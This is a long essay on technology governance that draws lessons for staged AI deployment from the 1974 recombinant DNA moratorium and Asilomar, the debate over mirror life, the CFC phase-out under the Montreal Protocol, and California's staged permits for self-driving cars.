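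The works also describe large differences between nuclear weapons and AI. AI is useful throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and it changes very fast. It is largely software, which is harder to monitor than uranium. There is no agreement about its dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more warheads bring a country little benefit once it is sure it can retaliate after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having.

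Critics conclude from such differences that the analogy is not much use. Hatz replies that it can be useful even where the policies do not transfer. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how the two situations differ. Researchers can also use it to see what is unlikely to work. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, counts against proposals that lock in one country's lead. And the analogy makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing their most dangerous technology to an international body.

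The warnings seem the most valuable of these, because they make people explain exactly why a policy worked. Inspectors can account for uranium because it is physical, scarce and measurable. A trained AI model has none of these properties, since anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Advanced computer chips share some of them, so some researchers propose controlling chips, though others would put more effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The value of making ambitious ideas discussable is harder to judge. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows that a government can take such a plan seriously for a few months, but nobody has ever carried one out.

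Hatz's selection of works also favours her conclusion. She included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Scholars who thought the comparison useless would have had little reason to write works that met these criteria.

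## Genetic engineering: a pause followed by gradual relaxation

In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments in genetic engineering, although nobody had yet been harmed. Scientists largely complied. The US government then introduced strict rules and relaxed them over several years as evidence came in. This was closer to staged deployment than the early history of nuclear power or nuclear weapons was, but the danger scientists feared may never have existed.

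The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A scientist cuts plasmids open with an enzyme and mixes them with fragments of DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some plasmids close with a piece of frog DNA inside, and the scientist puts these into bacteria, which copy the new DNA whenever they divide. Each bacterium has thousands of genes of its own and usually gains at most one, so it does not become half frog, as Talbot (1983) points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

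### The call for a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to work with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One step would have put some of that DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) adds that some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and that scientists who reviewed the evidence in 1973 found no sign of extra cancers among the several million people who received that vaccine.

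Meanwhile the technique became much easier. In 1972 a student in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen soon used it to combine two plasmids that each made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. Boyer described what the enzyme could do at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards.

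The Academy put Berg in charge. By then other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, this shocked him. His committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in July. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
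- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

The committee acknowledged that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. They disagreed sharply. One working group proposed a long and complicated set of restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter,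 now wanted to lift the moratorium without such restrictions.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, offered a way forward by promoting biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Lawyers added some pressure on the third evening by explaining who might be liable if somebody fell ill. One of them, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists failed to act. The organisers stayed up writing a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the original letter.

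### Matching precautions to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) required the strength of containment to match the estimated risk of the experiment. Precautions would be strictest at the beginning and change as scientists learned more.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
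| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards; weakened bacteria | Putting unidentified fragments of mammal DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers and treated waste; bacteria proven unable to spread | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |
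| Too high to proceed | None thought adequate | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, which resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. They also defined three levels of biological containment. The lowest, EK1, used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For the higher levels, scientists altered K-12 to need nutrients that are scarce in nature, or to die when exposed to sunlight and bile. The guidelines set a physical and a biological level for each kind of experiment.

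Using both barriers can greatly reduce the risk. If one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory and one escaped bacterium in a million can survive outside, only one in a trillion does both. Multiplying the probabilities is more reliable here than it was for aircraft engines, because a spill does not make the bacteria hardier. The biological barrier could still fail if somebody used an ordinary strain by mistake, and the Asilomar statement told scientists to test their weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

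### How the rules loosened

The levels were educated guesses, and the NIH committee had settled them partly by voting. The guidelines stated that without experimental data the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on", a passage that one speaker quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976).

Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The scientists at Asilomar had intended their decisions to be correctable, but NIH had not included a procedure for changing the guidelines. As a result, the guidelines stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while officials held hearings, wrote environmental assessments and fought lawsuits, including one filed to stop a study meant to measure the risk.

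The most important evidence came from a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the ones it considered least hazardous. It also let anyone propose further changes, which the public could comment on and the committee would debate in an open meeting before NIH decided.

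After that NIH revised the rules about every three months, drawing partly on experiments it had funded to assess the risks. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), lists the main steps. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. It reduced requirements again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether, after representatives of local safety committees had written to the NIH committee. In April 1981 two scientists, including David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

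By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard. By the rule of three, even one million clones without an accident would put the risk below about three in a million per clone. But that limit applies only to the kinds of experiment that scientists had done, and the rules had kept them from doing the ones they feared most. The Falmouth finding was stronger evidence for relaxing the rules on K-12 because it gave a biological reason to expect safety, though it gave no such reason for experiments with dangerous pathogens.

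### Why the pause held

The moratorium placed little burden on scientists. It covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months, and few groups were ready to do the work anyway. NIH also had power over most scientists in the field. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withhold support from scientists who broke its later guidelines.

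Companies had little to lose in 1974, because the technique had no practical uses yet. But Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent that same year, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that people could patent genetically engineered organisms. By then bacteria could make human insulin. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none passed, so no federal law made companies follow the guidelines, though most chose to. A moratorium that began in 1980 would still have had to restrain firms competing to sell valuable drugs, and NIH could not have threatened to cut off their funding.

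Fredrickson recalled that by 1976 the voluntary commitments from Asilomar were "losing their hold", even among academics. This was one reason he issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental review that opponents said the law required.

The 1974 pause worked while the technique was not widely accessible. By the time thousands of laboratories were using it, NIH was relaxing the rules, which is much easier than persuading thousands of laboratories to stop. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that a similar model might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks, but a pause may be harder to achieve under those conditions.

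### What the scientists left out

Berg chose whom to invite to Asilomar, and nearly all the participants were molecular biologists. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter, with biologists among its signatories, arguing that the field could not regulate itself wisely and that the public must take part. The meeting never formally discussed the letter. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes Baltimore telling an audience in 1974 that the meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy was this approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

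The organisers kept to laboratory safety and left out much of what worried other people, including who would profit from the technique and whether anyone should alter human genes. They also left out weapons. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention, an international ban that countries had begun signing in 1972, had largely settled that problem. For the same reason, the NIH committee decided in 1982 not to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was secretly running a large biological weapons programme that rules for American university laboratories could not affect.

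The public did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1976 the city council called for a six-month halt to research at the two highest physical containment levels and appointed a board to study the research. The members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended in January 1977 allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

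Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that self-policing by scientists was only a small part of how the United States came to govern the technique. Cambridge added a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, and other cities held similar debates. In their view this built public trust, which helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. It is hard to say how much it helped, because a city with two leading research universities would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. Since no hazard appeared, nobody can show that the inspections prevented one. The clearer gain was that people living near the laboratories could question the scientists and then impose legally binding rules. This is a practical answer to the question Collingridge left open of how people affected by a technology can gain influence over it.

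### A hazard that never appeared

The opposite criticism is that the scientists raised a false alarm. Fredrickson called their first caution honourable but thought it provoked a "dangerous overreaction", with years of hearings and threatened laws. According to Distillations, Berg said in a television interview in March 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he didn't know whether he would do it again.

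Wider participation might have made the rules less strict. Fredrickson thought the biologists who wrote the guidelines had too little advice, especially from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Anderson and a colleague had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 posed little risk of spreading plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the participants had little time to absorb it. Consulting more such specialists for a few months might have prevented years of unnecessary restrictions.

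If recombinant DNA in K-12 was never dangerous, ignoring the moratorium would have caused no harm either. The case is therefore not evidence that going slowly prevented a disaster. The pause was still sensible, because in 1974 nobody knew how the experiments would turn out, and finding out more was worth a seven-month delay.

The case also provides little evidence about whether regulators can correct a mistake by tightening the rules. Almost every major revision loosened them, which suited the scientists, their universities and the companies hoping to use their work. By 1981, far more people had careers and money invested in the technique, and we don't know whether NIH could have tightened the rules then if an experiment had gone badly.

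### Mirror life

Biologists now face a similar decision about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's molecules. Many biological molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and scientists think it would take at least a decade.

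In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror infection in people, animals or plants. Many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had worked towards building a mirror cell herself, much as Berg had planned the experiment he later worried about.

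Two months later, scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first meeting. Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again* reports broad agreement there on drawing red lines around mirror life and biological weapons research. Biosafety Now, which wants tighter control of research that creates new human viruses, calls mirror life "an easy target". This is a fair point, because scientists give up little by renouncing an organism that nobody can yet make, whereas restricting established virus research would disrupt laboratories and careers.

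The main objection to a halt concerns its scope. Mirror molecules are useful, for example as drugs that last longer because the body's enzymes struggle to break them down, and they cannot reproduce. A ban on making them would sacrifice those benefits to prevent the creation of mirror cells, which is much further off. But some of the same research would help somebody build a mirror cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, could produce such drugs cheaply and would also be a major step towards a living mirror bacterium.

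Scientists can study isolated mirror molecules to learn how immune systems respond to them, but they could not safely release a few mirror bacteria to see what happens. The 2024 warning rejected the kind of biological containment that had helped end the first moratorium, on the grounds that even deliberately weakened mirror bacteria could not be trusted. A halt on mirror bacteria would also have no obvious end date, and scientists would have to keep to it long after making them became easy.

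## Ozone-destroying chemicals: slow spread, late discovery of harm

Companies sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for more than forty years before anyone suggested that they could damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs spread gradually from one product to many, but decades of use did not reveal the harm. Governments later eliminated nearly all CFCs, even though whole industries had come to depend on them. The case is therefore evidence against the premise that limited use reveals harm, but it also shows that people can give up an entrenched technology.

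### A safe refrigerant

In the 1920s refrigerators contained ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found that compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon would do the same job without burning or poisoning anyone. Midgley showed this to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. (He had earlier discovered that adding lead to petrol stopped engines knocking, so he had a hand in two of the best-known delayed harms of the century.)

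Manufacturers first used CFCs in refrigerators, then in air conditioners. After the Second World War they also used them in spray cans and insulating foam, and later to clean electronic circuit boards. By 1974 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12.

CFCs were introduced carefully by the standards of the time. The known dangers were fire and poisoning in the room where the refrigerator stood, and CFCs removed both. A longer trial with more refrigerators would have been just as reassuring, because the harm was happening in the stratosphere.

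### Why forty years of use gave no warning

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and over several years air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, which holds most of the world's ozone. Ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O₃), and chlorine (Cl) destroys it in two steps:

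Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The loss is much worse over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of strong winds traps very cold air there in winter and spring. Clouds form in that air, and reactions on their particles allow chlorine and bromine to destroy far more ozone.

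The damage occurred far from where the chemicals were used, so nobody using hairspray in Ohio could have noticed it or traced it to the can. It was also cumulative, since each year's emissions added to a stock that barely shrank. The chemicals rose slowly, which delayed the damage, and the ozone loss then took years to exceed natural variation. Skin cancer from the extra ultraviolet light takes decades more to appear.

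Steady growth made the delay worse. Suppose emissions of CFC-12 rise by 7% a year, which doubles them every decade. A molecule of CFC-12 lasts about 102 years on average, so the atmosphere destroys only a small part of what factories release. With growth at that rate, the part is

1/(1 + 0.07 × 102) ≈ 0.12.

Emissions would then have to fall by about 88% just to stop the amount in the air from rising. Real growth was less regular, but the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (1990) gave a similar figure for CFC-12, a cut of 75% to 85%. A society that waited for visible harm and then halved its emissions would have kept adding to the damage.

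Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize for work on ozone, said in his 1995 lecture that the world had also been lucky. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he thought, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it. The harm was still survivable when people found it because industry had used chlorine, which it chose for reasons unrelated to ozone.

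### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chemists predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone before anyone had measured any loss. The British scientist James Lovelock had built an instrument that could detect CFCs at less than one part in a billion, and on a voyage to Antarctica in 1971 and 1972 he found CFC-11 in the air all the way. He wrote that it posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to it. In June 1974 they reported in *Nature* that only sunlight in the stratosphere would break CFCs down, and that the chlorine this released would destroy ozone.

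Americans began to buy fewer spray cans, and Oregon passed the first state ban in 1975. The federal government banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community agreed only to a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols. CFCs were easier to replace in spray cans than in other products because cheap alternative propellants already existed. World CFC production fell for several years, then rose again as other uses grew.

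Meanwhile the forecasts became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone. It raised the estimate to about 16% in 1979, then lowered it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. Someone following the best available science in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the aerosol bans were enough.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the early 1970s. None of the forecasts had predicted this hole in the ozone layer, because they had left out the reactions on cloud particles. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British team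 published. The team could detect the decline because the station had measured ozone in much the same way since the 1950s, long before anybody had a reason to worry about CFCs.

Two years later, on 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately set the hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. Aircraft were flying through the hole that month, and their measurements soon showed that chlorine was responsible. The treaty therefore began as a precaution, although news of the hole had surely made governments more willing to sign. Countries tightened it as evidence accumulated.

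| Year | Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal | Richer countries to halve CFC use by 1998; poorer countries get ten extra years |
| 1990 | London | Richer countries to end CFC use by 2000; a fund to help poorer countries, which must stop by 2010 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | Richer countries' CFC deadline brought forward to 1996; first limits on HCFCs, a milder substitute |
| 2007 | Montreal | Faster phase-out of HCFCs |
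| 2016 | Kigali | Gradual cuts in HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs but warm the climate |

### Why countries could give CFCs up

By 1987 CFCs were entrenched. An American industry group estimated that $135 billion worth of equipment in the United States depended on them. Yet countries have now phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office.

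CFCs were easier to control because a couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's supply. DuPont made about a quarter, and James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) emphasises its commercial interests. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits. A worldwide ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to supply.

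In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson doubts that DuPont had a substitute ready. The company had wound down its research on substitutes around 1980 and restarted it only in 1986, when new regulation looked likely. Parson gives more credit to the scientific assessments and to the treaty's technical panels, where engineers from the industries that used CFCs worked out how fast each use could end.

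The dates support Parson's account of why DuPont changed its mind. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its prospects in the market for substitutes had hardly changed in those three weeks. Those prospects do help explain why it gave in so quickly, because a company with nothing else to sell would probably have fought on.

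The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a simpler explanation in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). American officials had estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion over the long run, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By these estimates, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. This explains American support well, but the cost was low partly because the treaty itself pushed firms to find substitutes. Industry had said for years that many uses had no good substitute. Once they faced a deadline, electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water, or solder them so that they needed no cleaning.

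Poorer countries had little reason to join the treaty. CFCs were cheap, refrigerator use in these countries was growing fast, and richer countries had caused most of the damage. But the treaty restricted trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat held the agreement together, because staying out became more costly as more countries joined. His argument is hard to test because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

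The evidence that the fund led countries to join is more direct. China and India refused to join without financial help. After the London meeting created the fund, China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade measures probably did more than the fund to bring in countries that exported manufactured goods. The fund pays for projects such as converting a refrigerator factory to a different chemical. In November 2026, countries agreed on $695 million for the next three years, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier rounds.

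The treaty also included a procedure for correcting it, which the first American guidelines on recombinant DNA had lacked. Expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of members can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, and the new limits bind every member without another ratification. Revisions almost always tightened the limits, at a cost to companies that had invested in the old chemicals, whereas revisions to the recombinant DNA rules had almost always loosened them. This is better evidence than the earlier cases that regulators can correct a mistake even when industry dislikes the correction.

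The substitutes for CFCs also caused problems. HCFCs harm the ozone layer too, though less than CFCs. HFCs do not, but the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes them as very powerful greenhouse gases. HFC production and use peaked in 2023, seven years after countries agreed to cut them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). A few old uses of ozone-destroying chemicals have also been hard to end. In July 2026, delegates were still discussing the use of halon 1301, a bromine compound that puts out fires on aircraft, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

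### Stopping use and undoing damage

Richer countries ended nearly all their production of CFCs within nine years of signing the treaty. The CFCs already in the air are a separate problem, because nobody has a practical way to remove them. If emissions stopped completely, the fraction left after t years would be

e^(−t/lifetime),

where the lifetime is the average time a molecule survives in the atmosphere. UN assessments use about 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12. Fifty years after emissions stopped, the fractions left would be

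CFC-11: e^(−50/52) ≈ 0.38

CFC-12: e^(−50/102) ≈ 0.61.

Even after a century, 15% of the CFC-11 and 38% of the CFC-12 would remain.

Ozone can recover before the CFCs have gone, because recovery is usually measured against the ozone layer of 1980, when the air already contained plenty of CFCs. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, cites projections from the 2022 UN assessment, the most recent full one. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery over the Antarctic would then come nearly eighty years after the treaty was signed. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

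Emissions have not stopped completely, either. Old refrigerators and foam still leak CFCs, and the fund is helping 127 countries measure how much of these and other controlled chemicals remain in used equipment and unwanted stocks. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters expected only about 0.5% to leak into the air. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a study published in *Nature Communications* in April, which found that about 3.6% now leaks and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The study estimates that these leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. The UN's forecast for the world outside the polar regions is 2040, but the leaks explain only a small part of the difference, because the study's date would be about 2066 even without them. Countries had postponed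 a decision on the exemption in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

Slow recovery also makes it harder to check whether the remedy is working. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but in 2026 unusually strong winds around the pole produced the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA reports that the 2026 hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still held as much of the harmful chemicals as it did in 2000. Scientists can infer little about the trend from one year's hole, so they need decades of consistent measurements of both the ozone and the chemicals.

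Those measurements have already exposed cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. But the monitoring network is shrinking, and WMO has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their November 2026 meeting, countries discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

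Stopping the use of CFCs turned out to have a low control cost, in Collingridge's terms, but no amount of money would have repaired the ozone layer by 2000. Only earlier action could have reduced the damage. Paul Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The ozone layer can recover because sunlight breaks down CFCs and they cannot reproduce, so the amount in the air falls once people stop adding to it. If mirror bacteria escaped and found enough to eat, they would keep multiplying even after people stopped making them.

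## Self-driving cars: permission granted in stages

Self-driving cars are the first of these cases in which the technology is a form of AI, and the closest to staged deployment as the argument describes it. In California, a company has to test its cars at each step before the state allows the next, and the state can send it back a step. But much of what made this possible has to do with cars and roads rather than AI.

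Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009. Its project became the company Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by November 2026. A Waymo car detects its surroundings with cameras, radar and lasers. Software, much of it trained on recorded driving, identifies nearby objects, predicts how they will move, and steers and brakes accordingly. In confusing situations, a remote employee can advise the car.

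### Four steps to a paid ride

Two California agencies issue the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which self-driving cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services, decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) explains the DMV's April 2026 rule update, and *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* (CPUC) describes the passenger permits.

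| Step | Who is in the car | What the company must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained driver, ready to take over | Test the car in controlled conditions; show that it can pay $5 million in damages |
| Testing without a driver | Nobody in the driver's seat | Drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver; set up a link to remote staff |
| Carrying passengers free | Passengers, with or without a safety driver | Get a CPUC pilot permit; write a passenger safety plan if there is no driver |
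| Charging fares | Paying passengers, with or without a safety driver | Get a DMV deployment permit, which for driverless cars takes 50,000 driverless test miles and a safety case; then get a CPUC deployment permit |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car's hardware, software and operation are safe enough. Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, took several years to complete these steps. In 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge for rides with a safety driver (CPUC, 2022). Until then, those rides had to be free. In August 2023 the commission let both companies sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

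Fifty thousand miles is too few to show that a car drives safely. Human drivers in the areas Waymo serves have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a car that drove equally well would have an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. By the rule of three, a test of that length with no injury crashes shows only, with 95% confidence, that the car's rate is below 60 per million miles, about sixteen times the human rate. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case and on more frequent events, such as hard braking and system failures, which companies must also report.

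Each permit covers only certain areas, types of road, speeds, hours and weather. Engineers call these conditions the car's operational design domain. In 2022, according to the law firm Covington, Cruise could charge for rides in San Francisco only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could drive at any hour, at up to 65 miles per hour. Neither could operate in heavy fog or heavy rain.

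California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved conditions. The company must apply again to add an area or a type of road, remove a weather limit, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Each application needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. The rules for flying twin-engined jets over oceans are similar, but they set a maximum rate of engine failure for each step, while California sets no maximum crash rate.

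The DMV can also withdraw permission in stages, by cutting the number of cars, shrinking the area, banning a type of road, or requiring a safety driver again. It normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting or suspending a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then request a hearing, which the DMV must provide within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. A regulator that can impose a small restriction has less reason to hesitate than the Atomic Energy Commission had when its main choice was whether to let a finished power station open.

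These rules apply only in California. In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with safety drivers but without a permit. The DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was being tested with a safety driver, which is supposed to be the safest stage, but the driver had been looking at a phone.

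### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the self-driving cars had no fatal crashes at all, the distance needed for 95% confidence would be

ln 20 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

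A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To get within 20% of the true rate, with the same confidence, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

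In July 2026, Waymo probably passed the 275 million miles that the first calculation requires. It reports having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, up from just over 220 million three months earlier. It could drive so far only because it already had a large commercial service, which fits what Kalra and Paddock predicted.

Waymo hasn't met the other condition, that nobody dies. At least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another driver then hit him. The Waymo cars do not seem to have been at fault, but the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes where one of the drivers was blameless. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271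 million miles, which is too close to two to show a difference between Waymo and human drivers.

The comparison is rough in other ways. The human figure covers rural highways, while Waymo drives mainly in cities. The human figure also divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, which makes a single fleet look worse than it is. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles. A self-driving car that drives 100 miles and collides with a vehicle outside its fleet has had one crash in 100 miles, although it has crashed no more often than either human driver.

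Waymo also keeps changing its software and counts the miles of all versions together, so some of its 271 million miles were driven with software it no longer uses. The RAND calculation assumes that the car stays the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

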